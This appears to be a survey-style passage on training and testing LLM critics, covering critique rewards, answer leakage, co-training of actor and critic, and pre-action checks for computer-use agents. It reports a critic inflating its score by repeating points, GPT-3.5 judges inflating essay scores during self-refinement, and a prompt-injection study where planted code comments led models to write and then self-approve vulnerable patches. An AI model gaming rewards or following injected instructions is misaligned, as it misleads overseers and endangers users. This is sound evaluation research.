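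A critic can raise its score by repeating a valid point. Suppose a human noted two flaws, and the critic finds one of them and invents another. Precision and recall are both 0.5, so F1 is 0.5 and the critic gets no bonus. If it makes the valid point four times and the grader counts each repetition as a match, precision rises to 0.8, F1 rises to about 0.62, and the critic gets the full bonus for the same two ideas. Wang and colleagues fixed this by telling the grading model to check for repeated points first. The scoring prompt in *EnGRICH* (2026) includes the same check and counts only unique arguments.

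With these corrections, rewarding the content of critiques helped. Wang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter critic chose the better response 63.4% of the time on average across seven tests, compared with 61.6% for a version rewarded only for its choices. (The paper reports 64.8% for the first figure, but its seven individual scores average 63.4%.) The critiques were also more useful for revision. When Gemini 2.5 Pro revised a smaller model's answers to a set of programming problems, it scored 87.2% with these critiques and 82.3% with the choice-only version's. On competition mathematics, the scores were 68.4% and 67.0%.

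Human critiques are expensive, so Wang and colleagues had only some of their training examples annotated and trained a second model to predict the reward for the rest. They had to keep updating this model as the critic changed. When they froze it, its accuracy declined steadily during training.

Scores can diverge from quality even without training. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) started with 23 college admission essays written by applicants. In each of five rounds, GPT-3.5 scored, criticised and rewrote every essay. Human annotators later scored the same versions against the same written criteria, without knowing which round each came from.

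The model and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. As the rounds went on, the model's scores rose well above the human ones, and the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the conversation rather than from a general bias towards machine-written text.

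The gap between model and human scores was clear when the author and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and statistically insignificant when they saw different numbers. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller and human scores rose in the later rounds. These models are old, but the results support the simple precaution of not showing the grading model the conversation that produced the revision.

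### Hiding the answer from the critique

The usual defence against answer leakage is to search the critique for the answer and remove it. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) defines leakage as any explicit statement of the correct answer and masks the words that reveal it. This would catch "The original price was $100" but not "Divide $80 by 0.8", which leaves the actor only a division to do. There is no sharp line between a complete diagnosis and a solution. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) describes a real case in which feedback on a question that asked learners to match causes with effects never named the correct option, but explained the pairs so fully that only one option remained.

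CriticOPD, a training method from *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), shows the effects of leakage. It builds on *on-policy distillation* (OPD), in which a small student model writes a solution and a larger teacher model scores each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. This works badly once the student has made a mistake, because the teacher tends to continue the same faulty reasoning. On problems the teacher could usually solve, its success rate fell from 82% when it started from scratch to 29% when it continued from late in a wrong solution.

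Yet the teacher could still recognise mistakes in the solutions it failed to continue correctly. Between 73% and 81% of the errors it pointed out were real, according to another model that had the answer key, and the share hardly depended on whether the teacher could finish the solution. CriticOPD makes use of this ability in four steps:

1. The teacher reads the student's wrong solution together with the correct answer and lists the errors, with a short suggestion for each.
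2. The student keeps its solution up to the last listed error and rewrites the rest after reading this feedback.
3. The teacher scores the rewritten part with the feedback in view.
4. The student learns from those scores without seeing the feedback, so it doesn't need a critique once training is over.

The critic's instructions forbid it to reveal the answer or an expression that evaluates to it. But the main version of CriticOPD then adds the correct answer to the end of the feedback anyway. A second version leaves it out, and also deletes any listed error whose explanation contains the answer, unless the student's own solution already contained it. The researchers compared these and other versions by training a 1.7-billion-parameter student and averaging its accuracy over six mathematics tests:

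| Feedback during training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary OPD, no feedback | 50.2% |
| Critique and answer | 54.6% |
| Critique, with the answer filtered out | 53.7% |
| Answer only | 48.7% |
| Generic statement that the solution contains errors | 53.1% |

Feedback that gave only the answer was worse than no feedback. The researchers think this is probably because the student's rewrite jumped to the given answer without correcting the derivation, so training taught the student to state answers rather than work them out. In the coat example, it would learn to write "$100" after the same faulty calculation. Leaking the answer can therefore appear to help in a single revision but harm a model trained on that revision.

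The evidence that the critique's specific content helps is weaker. The filtered critique beat the generic statement by only 0.6 points, and the researchers regard differences below about 0.5 as comparable to the variation between training runs. The generic version achieved about two-thirds of CriticOPD's gain over ordinary OPD. However, it still relied on the critic, because the student restarted at the last error the critic had found, and knowing where to restart may have helped more than the explanation.

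In another comparison, averaged over three training runs, full feedback beat the generic statement by 1.8 points. But the full feedback included the answer, so this doesn't isolate the value of the critique either. The trained student also wrote solutions nearly twice as long as the OPD student's, and it did worse when both had to finish within 8,000 tokens.

### Testing critics through their corrections

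Verdicts are a poor guide to the quality of a critique, so Tang, Li and colleagues designed *RealCritic* to score each critique by the correction it leads to. A model reads a solution, criticises it step by step, and writes a corrected version that keeps every step before the first error. The critique counts as good if the corrected answer is right. The test uses eight sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Models critique either their own solutions or solutions from other models, half of which are right.

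| Model | Solving directly | After critiquing its own solutions | After critiquing other models' solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

Only o1-mini, an early reasoning model, improved its own solutions, and even this result is doubtful. Its largest gains were on two test sets where its first attempts had been unusually poor. On one of them, a set of school science questions, it first scored 68.1%, while every other model scored above 86%. Some of its first answers on these two sets may have been in the wrong format. Without the two sets, its scores fell by an average of 2.9 points.

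Half of the other models' solutions were already right, and all six models scored above 50% after critiquing them. Tang and colleagues present this as a gain from critique. But four of the six would have answered more questions correctly by solving the problems themselves. On GPQA's science questions, half of the solutions given to Qwen2.5-72B were right, but 26.8% of its final answers were, compared with 38.9% when it worked alone.

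A high score on *RealCritic* can therefore come from solving the problem rather than criticising, which is answer leakage within a single response. Tang and colleagues anticipated this and wrote an automatic check for responses that solve the problem before critiquing. Experts reviewed 100 responses and found that 98% put the critique first, as required, so the researchers left the check out of the standard test. But the order of the text is weak evidence, because a model can work out its own answer while appearing to check a step, and then object because the two answers differ.

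Newer tests separate some of these abilities. *MMPCBench* (2026) gives models flawed inputs that combine text and images, and measures whether they notice the flaw without being asked. For the flaws they notice, it scores the diagnosis and the proposed remedy separately. The leaked answer to the coat problem could score well on remedy but should score badly on diagnosis.

*EnGRICH* compares critiques with reference critiques and also tests them through revision, using two frozen models on mathematics, programming and open-ended requests. But its revision test compares answering once with a process of sampling several answers, selecting among them and editing, so a better result could come from the selection even if the critique added nothing.

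*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) uses a more controlled design for video descriptions. It starts with human critiques that are accurate, complete and constructive, and has a language model spoil one of these qualities at a time. If the same actor revises the same description once with the original critique and once with the spoiled one, the difference between the two revisions shows how much that quality matters. The same design could test the rewards described here. A sound reward should fall when someone replaces a real flaw in the critique with an invented one and leaves the verdict unchanged.

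## Training the actor to use critiques and then do without them

Even a correct critique doesn't change the output if the actor ignores it. Most of the methods so far train one partner and freeze the other, which makes the critic's effect easier to measure but limits both. A frozen critic keeps giving advice that suited an earlier actor. If a shopping agent used to fail by using the wrong command format but now fails by buying the wrong size, reminders about the format no longer help. A frozen actor may keep ignoring good advice, so the critic can only learn to give the kind of advice that this actor already follows. In 2026 several groups therefore trained the actor as well, and some tried to make it succeed without critiques.

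### Correct feedback that goes unused

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2025) measured how much models gain from nearly perfect feedback. Whenever a solver model answered a question wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake, with access to the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. A filter masked the final answer in the explanation. The solver could try again up to ten times. Claude 3.7 and several Llama models improved quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, even the best models ended 15 to 25 percentage points (roughly five to eight problems) below the accuracy they could have reached by using all the feedback.

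The researchers then had another model, o4-mini, classify the questions that Claude 3.7 never got right. Depending on the task, it attributed between 62.8% and 100% of them to the solver's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with its labels 96% of the time. The feedback category is broad, and would probably include cases where the solver understood a hint but couldn't finish the algebra. Overconfidence, familiarity with the subject and the number of reasoning steps didn't explain the failures. Discarding answers that the solver had already tried did raise scores, so repetition was part of the problem.

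Models can repeat a mistake almost exactly after feedback. The small agents in *Feedback That Backfires* never wrote a certain faulty tool call before seeing it fail, but reproduced it token for token in 19% of cases afterwards. *Seq@K* (2026) describes a model that answered an off-topic question about painting when it should have declined. After feedback saying so, it kept making the same argument and changed only the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to painting commissions. All five attempts failed for the same reason. In other cases, a revision addressed every point in the feedback but broke a requirement that the draft had met.

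How a system passes critiques to the actor also matters. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 competition mathematics problems under two arrangements. In one, a pipeline, a planner broke the problem down, a solver answered it and a reviewer commented. In the other, a shared discussion, three peers worked on one answer and all had to approve it before submission.

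| | Pipeline | Shared discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful critiques that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Rate of repairs guided by a reviewer | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline's reviewer was right more often, but the solver kept its answer after two thirds of the useful critiques. The pipeline and the discussion also differ in other ways (the discussion generated about 50% more text), so the solver's failure to act on critiques may not explain the whole gap in accuracy. Within the pipeline, requiring the solver to acknowledge each critique lowered accuracy, while putting the reviewer's guidance directly into the solver's working context closed part of the gap.

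### ECHO: updating the critic and the actor together

Kim and colleagues took turns training the critic and the actor. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, update both in every step, using a method they call ECHO. The actor is an agent that performs tasks such as shopping on a simulated website (WebShop) or running simulated science experiments (SciWorld). The critic is a separate model that starts from the same base. A training step goes like this:

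1. The actor attempts a task, and the environment scores the attempt between 0 and 1.
2. The critic reads the attempt and its score, and writes eight critiques.
3. The actor tries the task again eight times, once with each critique, and the environment scores the new attempts.
4. GRPO updates the actor according to the eight new scores, and updates the critic according to how much each critique improved on the first attempt.

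If s₀ is the first score and s₁ the new one, the critic earns

ln[(1 − s₀ + η) / (1 − s₁ + η)],

where η = 0.1 keeps the formula finite at a perfect score. An improvement from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05, while one from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29. Li and colleagues wanted the critic to keep looking for small faults in attempts that are already nearly perfect.

GRPO cancels part of this effect when it divides by the spread of the rewards. If half the critiques in a group raise the score by 0.05 and the other half don't change it, the advantages are the same whether the attempt started at 0.10 or 0.90. The shape of the reward curve matters only when a group contains at least three different scores. With scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, a linear reward makes the step from 0.9 to 1.0 worth a quarter of the step from 0.5 to 0.9, while the logarithm makes it worth 63%. The logarithm still seems to help. When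 Li and colleagues replaced it with the plain difference s₁ − s₀, a 4-billion-parameter actor's final score fell from 90.0 to 86.7 on WebShop and from 82.9 to 78.6 on SciWorld.

They also froze the critic and left everything else unchanged. The table adds ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and DeepSearch, whose questions require repeated searches:

| Training of Qwen3-4B | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch |
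|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without critiques | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 |
| ECHO, frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 |
| ECHO | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 |

On ALFWorld and SciWorld, the actor did worse with the frozen critic than with no critic. Li and colleagues attribute this to stale advice, but the frozen critic apparently was never trained, so the table may only show that trained critics are better than untrained ones. Freezing a critic halfway through training would separate the two explanations. The training curves give some support to the stale-advice explanation, since on WebShop the frozen critic did well early and fell behind later.

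A better test of staleness compares critic-guided revision with plain re-sampling at three points in training. For each task, the actor made eight new attempts with critiques and eight without. The researchers averaged each set and subtracted the score of the first attempt:

| Environment | Stage of training | Gain from re-sampling | Gain with critiques | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Early | +0.81 | +6.54 | 5.73 |
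| WebShop | Middle | +0.59 | +5.42 | 4.83 |
| WebShop | Late | +0.23 | +7.54 | 7.31 |
| SciWorld | Early | +0.32 | +2.82 | 2.50 |
| SciWorld | Middle | +0.43 | +3.65 | 3.22 |
| SciWorld | Late | +0.34 | +3.78 | 3.44 |

The critiques helped most late in training, when the actor had less room to improve, whereas stale advice would have helped least then. However, the re-sampling column is a weak control. A fresh attempt should score about the same as the first on average, so gains near zero are expected. The critic had also seen the official score, while the re-sampling actor had not. A stricter control would give the actor its score and a generic request to do better.

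Training also made the actor more responsive to critiques. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each new attempt resolved the problem named in the critique. Excluding unclear cases, the share of attempts that did so rose from 75% early in training to 95% late in training on WebShop, and from 75% to 90% on SciWorld. Meanwhile, the critiques became more specific. The share that pinpointed an error rose from 13% to 42% on WebShop and from 10% to 47% on SciWorld.

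ECHO's critic sees the official score and is told to write "none" when that score is perfect, so it never has to decide whether an attempt is good. This keeps it from approving flawed attempts during training, but leaves open how well it would do without a score.

### ICRL: deleting the critique from the prompt

ECHO's actor learns from attempts it makes when given a critique, so it could come to depend on critiques. In *ICRL*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) observe that an agent may fail a task, succeed after a critique, and fail again once the critique is removed. Their method trains the agent to succeed without the critique.

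ICRL uses a single model as both solver and critic, with a different prompt for each role. If the solver fails a task, the critic critiques the attempt and the solver tries again. The critic's reward is 1 if the new attempt succeeds. Otherwise, it is the change in the task score, which is zero for pass/fail tasks. Both roles update the same parameters, but ICRL calculates their advantages separately because success at the task and success at helping with a retry aren't on the same scale.

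When a retry succeeds, ICRL deletes the critique from the prompt and trains the solver to produce the same attempt from the task alone. The solver might have been very unlikely to write that text without the critique, so ICRL multiplies each token's update by

w = P(token | task, earlier tokens) / P(token | task, critique, earlier tokens),

with an upper limit on w. Suppose a critique advises a household agent to look in the fridge. The agent writes "go to the fridge", and the word "go" has a probability of 0.9 with or without the critique, so its weight is 1. The word "fridge" has a probability of 0.8 with the critique and 0.04 without it, so its weight is only 0.05.

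This correction keeps training close to what the solver might do unaided, but it gives the least weight to "fridge", the word the solver most needs to learn. The solver can still learn it gradually, because each successful update makes the word a little more likely without the critique, which raises its weight the next time.

On ALFWorld, the average weight started below 1 and rose during training, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign that the solver was absorbing the corrections. But the weight would also approach 1 if the solver began to ignore critiques, since the two probabilities would then be equal. Accuracy without critiques is more informative:

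| Training | Agent tasks, Qwen3-4B | Agent tasks, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.2 | 52.8 | 68.3 |
| Critique-GRPO | 55.9 | 56.6 | 73.3 |
| ICRL | 57.0 | 57.8 | 75.3 |

ICRL beat ordinary GRPO by 5 to 8 points. Critique-GRPO, an earlier method that learns from critiques without training the critic, had already achieved most of that gain, and ICRL beat it by only 1 to 2 points. Removing the token weights from ICRL lowered its average over four groups of tasks from 69.8 to 67.8.

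The solver could still benefit from criticism after training. When it retried its failures with ICRL's critiques, success rose from 90.5% to 95.0% on ALFWorld and from 76.0% to 78.5% on WebShop. Untrained critics with 20 and 32 billion parameters did about equally well, though their critiques were 4 to 16 times as long. Some of these gains must come from the extra attempt, since retrying only failures can't turn a success into a failure. This comparison didn't include a retry without a critique, so it can't show how much.

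In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) store each lesson separately. After a failure, their agent reflects on what went wrong, writes up to 24 short training examples and uses them to train a small add-on to its parameters, called an adapter. It reloads the adapter for similar tasks. On GAIA, a set of research tasks for AI assistants, success rose from 38.8% to 55.8%. Storing the lessons in adapters scored 10.3 points higher than putting the same reflections in the prompt.

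Part of that rise comes from retrying tasks the agent had just failed. Counting a task as solved if any of three ordinary attempts succeeded already gave a gain of 10.9 points. Adapters trained on easier GAIA tasks raised success on harder, unseen ones by 10.5 points, which is better evidence that the lessons last. However, loading the wrong adapter made the agent perform worse than loading none.

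### Learning to predict the feedback

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, used a judge that comments on answers during training but isn't available afterwards. The judge was a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the learner was Llama-3.1-8B. The learner answers, reads the comment and answers again. If r₀ and r₁ are the rewards for the two answers, the *return* is

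R = r₀ + γr₁.

Training reinforces the first answer according to R and the second according to r₁, each relative to the average of its group. The first answer therefore gets credit for a later success, as it would in SCoRe with a discount factor above zero. R is 1 + γ when both answers are right and only γ when the second corrects the first, so a deliberate mistake lowers R. But most of the experiments generated no second answer when the first was right. If the missing answer counts as zero, R is 1 for a right first answer and γ for a corrected one. With γ at 1, these would be equal, and training would not favor getting the first answer right over correcting it later.

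In practice, training on this return improved first answers about as much as ordinary GRPO without feedback did. Song and colleagues therefore tested two additions. *Feedback prediction* trains the learner to write the judge's comment c after seeing the question x and its own answer y, by adding the loss

−log π(c | x, y).

This provides a training signal even when every answer in a group is wrong and GRPO has nothing to compare. In a puzzle about finding the shortest path through a grid, a model trained with ordinary GRPO got stuck answering that no path existed. The judge's comments pointed out legal moves, and the model had to represent what it had missed to learn to predict those comments.

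The other addition, *self-distillation*, trains the learner to give its second answer in response to the original question alone. The second answer's advantage is its reward, r₁, minus the average reward of the first answers. Suppose two of eight first answers are right, and all eight are right after feedback. Each second answer then has an advantage of +0.75, whereas comparing the second answers with one another would give them all zero.

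Self-distillation doesn't use token weights like ICRL's. When Song and colleagues tried clipped versions of these weights, training became less stable and accuracy fell. Lin and colleagues, however, gained two points from weighting. The results may conflict because a much larger model wrote the comments in Song and colleagues' experiments, which could shift the learner's answers further from what it would write unaided.

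These are the accuracies on the first answer and after one comment from the judge. Knights and Knaves is a logic puzzle about people who always lie or always tell the truth:

| Training | Knights and Knaves, first → second | Shortest Path, first → second | MATH, first → second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% → 11.9% | 3.4% → 3.4% | 37.6% → 58.3% |
| Return only | 35.2% → 63.6% | 38.4% → 83.6% | 52.3% → 69.2% |
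| With self-distillation | 80.2% → 89.6% | 83.0% → 89.2% | 54.8% → 72.5% |
| With feedback prediction | 88.0% → 91.0% | 90.5% → 97.6% | 56.7% → 77.1% |

Both additions improved first answers greatly on the puzzles and slightly on mathematics, where ordinary GRPO reached 52.6%. Self-distillation did worse when the judge only marked answers right or wrong, so the content of the comments mattered.

A model that can predict the judge's comments can also criticise its own answers. On mathematics, rewarding these self-critiques when they led to successful revisions did little to improve revision. Training the model to predict the judge's comments as well helped considerably more, although the improvement levelled off after a few rounds. *Critique-Coder* (2025) also found that practising criticism can improve a model's unaided work. Mixing rewards for correct critiques into ordinary reinforcement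 learning raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on a programming test by 2.4 points, but training on critiques alone did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Telling absorption from collapse

When a model learns from critiques to make fewer mistakes in its first attempts, critiques have less to fix, so the net gain from feedback shrinks even though training worked. On Shortest Path, the model trained on the return alone gained 45.2 points from feedback, while the better model, which also predicted feedback, gained only 7.1 and would rank last by net gain.

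However, if revision broke no right answers, the two models fixed similar shares of their wrong drafts. The first fixed 45.2 of the 61.6 points it had got wrong, or 73%, and the second fixed 7.1 of 9.5, or 75%. The second model used feedback just as well but had fewer errors to fix. On Knights and Knaves, the share fell from 44% to 25%. This drop is harder to interpret because the model that predicted feedback got only about 24 of the 200 test puzzles wrong, and these may have been the hardest ones.

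Behaviour collapse, in which the model stops revising, can produce almost the same scores. Here is an invented example in which revision never breaks a right answer:

| Model | First attempt | After critique | Net gain | Own wrong drafts fixed | Corrupted drafts fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 62% | +12 | 24% | 30% |
| After absorption | 80% | 82% | +2 | 10% | 65% |
| After collapse | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0% | 2% |

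First-attempt accuracy shows that both trained models learned something, but not whether they can still revise. When their drafts are still wrong, the number they fix differs by only two problems in a hundred, which could easily be chance. The models differ clearly on the corrupted drafts. A researcher makes each of these by taking a correct solution and changing a step so that the answer becomes wrong, then gives the model the draft with an accurate critique of that step. The researcher can choose problems that the model normally solves, so difficulty no longer explains a failure.

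This test also needs a condition without the critique, since Qwen3-8B, without help, repaired about half of the errors Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted. It should also include correct drafts, so that a model that changes everything scores worse. Planted errors may differ from a model's own, as they did in Pair-SFT's repair test, so wrong drafts the model wrote before training would be a useful second set.

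Song and colleagues' puzzle solvers mostly learned to avoid mistakes in the first place, whereas the model in *ReCrit*, before Xu and colleagues added the finalisation module, mostly learned to fix them afterwards. Training raised its first-attempt accuracy only from about 45.3% to 46.6%, but tripled the share of wrong drafts that it fixed, from about 5% to 15%.

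## Critics that check an agent's action before it is taken

ECHO's critic reads a finished attempt along with its score. That works in a simulated shop, where the agent can start again, but in a real shop the agent might already have paid for the wrong item. Other critics therefore check each action, such as a click, a command or a payment, before the agent carries it out.

Checking an action before it is taken is harder than checking an answer. A solution to a mathematics problem contains most of what a critic needs to judge it, whereas the effect of a click depends on how a program will respond. Most proposed actions are fine, and a long task gives the critic many chances to block one by mistake. If a critic wrongly blocks 10% of good actions, a task with 19 good actions has an 86% chance of at least one needless interruption. But some of the errors a critic misses cannot be undone. The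 threshold for objecting derived earlier treats all errors as equally serious, but a 5% chance that a click will delete the only copy of a file justifies stopping it, while a 5% chance that a scroll is pointless does not.

Even reversible errors become harder to repair as the agent goes on. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, collected failures of agents that operate a computer through its screen. They reset the computer to the moment after the mistake, or to one, three or five actions later, and had other agents take over. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 55.1% of the tasks when it took over immediately and 33.5% when it took over five actions later, while GPT-5.1 completed 23.4% and 11.2%. On taking over, Qwen3-VL-Plus recognised the error 65.4% of the time and GPT-5.1 33.9%. At least one agent had already failed each task, so some of the low scores reflect hard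 tasks, but the decline with each delay is good evidence that catching errors early helps.

### A model reviewing its own actions

The cheapest critic is the agent itself, because the model is already running and has the history of the task in front of it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether this arrangement affects its judgement. They had models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate code changes and computer actions in three formats:

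- in a new conversation, where the user presents the action
- in the same conversation, one turn after the model produced the action
- in the same response that produced the action.

They also varied whether the rating model or another model had produced the action. Models generally rated the same action as safer and more correct when it was presented as their own, and the effect was strongest when they had actually produced it.

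The researchers tested code changes meant to repair real software, then calculated the chance that a working change gets a higher rating than a failing one. This was 99% when the model rated its own changes in a new conversation, 92% when it rated them one turn after writing them, and 89% when it rated them in the same response. In the last two cases, it stayed at 99% if another model had written the changes. The bias raised ratings more for failing changes, which a critic most needs to catch, than for working ones.

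Another experiment used *prompt injection*, in which someone plants text that leads a model to do something unsafe. The researchers added comments to source code that looked like notes from its maintainers and encouraged insecure programming, then kept only the cases where the model followed the comments and wrote a vulnerable patch. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it was presented as the model's own work. Because of this selection, the figure describes how badly self-review can fail after a mistake and doesn't measure how often agents approve unsafe code.

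The bias depended on where the action appeared in the conversation. Khullar and colleagues describe it as affecting actions that models believe they took, but belief may not be the cause, since telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch usually moved its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Giving the model more room to reason didn't reliably reduce the bias.

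A critic that shares the actor's weights and context is biased mainly by the context. The same model was much better at rating actions in a new conversation. Developers can avoid most of this bias by copying the task and the proposed action into a new conversation, although the model then has to process the history again, which takes more compute. A new conversation won't help with errors the model can't recognise in any context, and Lu and colleagues found that models tend to accept wrong answers from other models in their own family.

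The results are also relevant to training methods such as SCoRe, which has a model revise its answer in the same conversation. Khullar and colleagues didn't test models trained to correct themselves, and such training may reduce the bias. To find out, researchers would need to test a critic on actions it has just produced, because testing it on a fixed set of other models' actions can miss the bias.

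### Checking a plan one action at a time

A critic can check a plan, or list of actions, before the agent carries out any of it. In the 2023 study *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, GPT-4 approved most of its own invalid plans for Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 problems with a single plan, 55 when it checked and revised its own plans, and 88 when a conventional program checked them instead. Accurate verdicts accounted for most of the difference between the two checkers. GPT-4 solved 37 of 50 problems when the program reported only whether a plan was valid, and 43 when the program also identified the first error.

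Two years later, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, obtained much better results without any training. They told the model to go through the plan and, for each action,

1. look up the conditions that the rules require
2. check whether those conditions hold
3. write down the state of the puzzle after the action.

Suppose block C sits on block A and the plan begins with "pick up A". The rules allow the agent to pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it, so the check fails at the first action. A critic that reads the plan as a whole can easily miss this kind of error, especially if it arises only after several moves.

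If the critique rejected the plan, the model wrote a new one with its earlier plans and critiques in view, up to ten times. Gemini 1.5 Pro's results were:

| Problems | First plan | With self-critique | With a checking program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Logistics (parcel deliveries) | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
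| Logistics, harder version | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mini-Grid (rooms and keys) | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |

The first row also includes voting, in which the model critiqued each plan five times and followed the majority. Without voting, the result was 85.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each gained more than 21 points on the same problems.

The researchers then removed parts of the method one after another, using 1,000 other problems with 3–7 blocks. First plans were right 55% to 57% of the time in every version:

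| Critique method | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Five votes and eight worked examples | 84.6% |
| No voting | 79.7% |
| No worked examples either | 79.5% |
| No rules of the puzzle either | 74.4% |
| No three-step procedure either | 64.0% |
| No instruction to check each action either | 57.5% |

The model in the last row still reasoned about the plan before giving a verdict, but critique added less than two points. The newer model alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement since 2023, and the rules don't either, because GPT-4 also had them. Checking each action and keeping track of the state made the biggest difference. A capable model was still necessary, since the smaller Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, didn't improve on Blocksworld with this method.

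Wrong approvals remained the main error, and Bohnet and colleagues found that the model very rarely rejected a valid plan. Each wrong approval ends the process, so further rounds can't correct it. Sometimes the planner limited accuracy, though. When the researchers gave the blocks and moves misleading names, self-critique raised accuracy from 22.3% to 37.8%, and using a perfect checker instead did no better (37.3%).

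These puzzles have complete written rules, so a model can work out exactly what each action will do. Nobody has such rules for every website and phone app, so a critic that checks clicks has to learn from examples how programs usually respond.

### Learning to judge clicks

In *Look Before You Leap*, Wanyan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter critic called GUI-Critic-R1. Given the screen and a proposed action, it predicts the result, judges whether the action is correct and suggests a better one if necessary. They trained it on about 11,000 phone actions. The correct actions come from public records of completed tasks, and the incorrect ones are actions that a model proposed on the same screens and that failed both a rule-based check and a check by GPT-4o.

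About 6,000 of the examples include reasoning written by a model that had not seen the correct verdict. The researchers kept the reasoning only if its verdict and suggestion matched the labels. This avoids the problem with the hints in CTRL's first stage.

After imitation, the critic trained with GRPO on the reward

0.8 × verdict + 0.1 × suggestion + 0.1 × format.

Each term is 1 or 0, and none depends on the actor's revision. The suggestion term is 1 if a language model judges the suggestion similar to the action in the record, so a different action that would also work may score 0.

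GRPO can magnify the effect of the suggestion reward, even though its weight is only 0.1. If all six critiques in a group have the right verdict and format but only three have a good suggestion, the rewards are 1.0 and 0.9, which GRPO normalizes to advantages of +1 and −1. Once the critic usually gets the verdict right, much of the remaining training signal comes from the suggestions. Adding the suggestion reward raised the share of good suggestions from 47.7% to 52.4% on new instructions, and verdict accuracy from 66.0% to 69.2%.

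On apps that didn't appear in training, the trained critic's verdicts were 58.8% accurate, compared with 57.0% for the untrained model, a difference of two actions out of 114. On websites, accuracy was 63.1%, up from 59.1%. GPT-4o did better than the trained critic on both.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *OS-Oracle*, trained a critic on about 310,000 actions on phones, websites and desktop computers. They made the bad actions by altering good ones. In some, the agent types before clicking on the text field or repeats a click that has already worked. In others, it clicks on the wrong element, stops too early or too late, or fails to go back from an unexpected screen. GPT-4o was then given the type of error and wrote an explanation for each label.

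Their 7-billion-parameter critic first imitated these explanations and then trained with GRPO on

0.9 × verdict + 0.05 × format + 0.05 × consistency.

The consistency term is 1 if the explanation agrees with the verdict. A program counts approving and disapproving words, and if the counts are equal, another model decides. In a separate comparison, this term raised consistency from 90.5% to 99.6%, while verdict accuracy fell from 66.1% to 65.3%. A critique that invents a flaw and then answers "No" is still consistent, so this term can't replace meta-verification.

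The researchers tested the critic on 738 actions that people had labelled, about half of them good. It judged 68.0% of the actions correctly, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model and 68.2% for GPT-5.

The two groups disagree about where bad examples should come from. Wu and colleagues found that training on their altered actions raised accuracy to 60.0%, while training on bad actions identified by GPT-4o lowered it to 55.4%, probably because many of the labels were wrong. Wanyan and colleagues found that replacing real mistakes with random actions left their critic at chance (50.5%). Both results make sense if bad examples must be both plausible and correctly labelled. Altered actions may still not cover important errors. Bu and colleagues compared agents' real failures with three other training sets and found that those sets mostly contained simple, immediately visible errors, while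 agents also made planning errors that became apparent only several actions later.

*A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, 2026) addresses two other weaknesses of critics. Critics often rely on the agent's description of its action. In one example, an agent described its action as clicking the "Sales" menu but gave the coordinates of the "Catalog" icon beside it, and GUI-Critic-R1 approved the action. Critics also tend not to account for what the agent has already tried.

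HiViG, an 8-billion-parameter critic, updates a short summary of what the agent has achieved before the agent chooses an action. After the agent proposes a click, the system draws a red X at that position on the screenshot, and HiViG judges what lies under it. HiViG was trained on 20,000 examples of summarising and 32,000 of judging. Half of the judging examples contain good actions and half contain altered ones. Another model wrote the reasoning, and for 30% of the examples the researchers hid the agent's description so that the critic had to look at the screen. HiViG learned only by imitation, without reinforcement learning.

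### What happens after an objection

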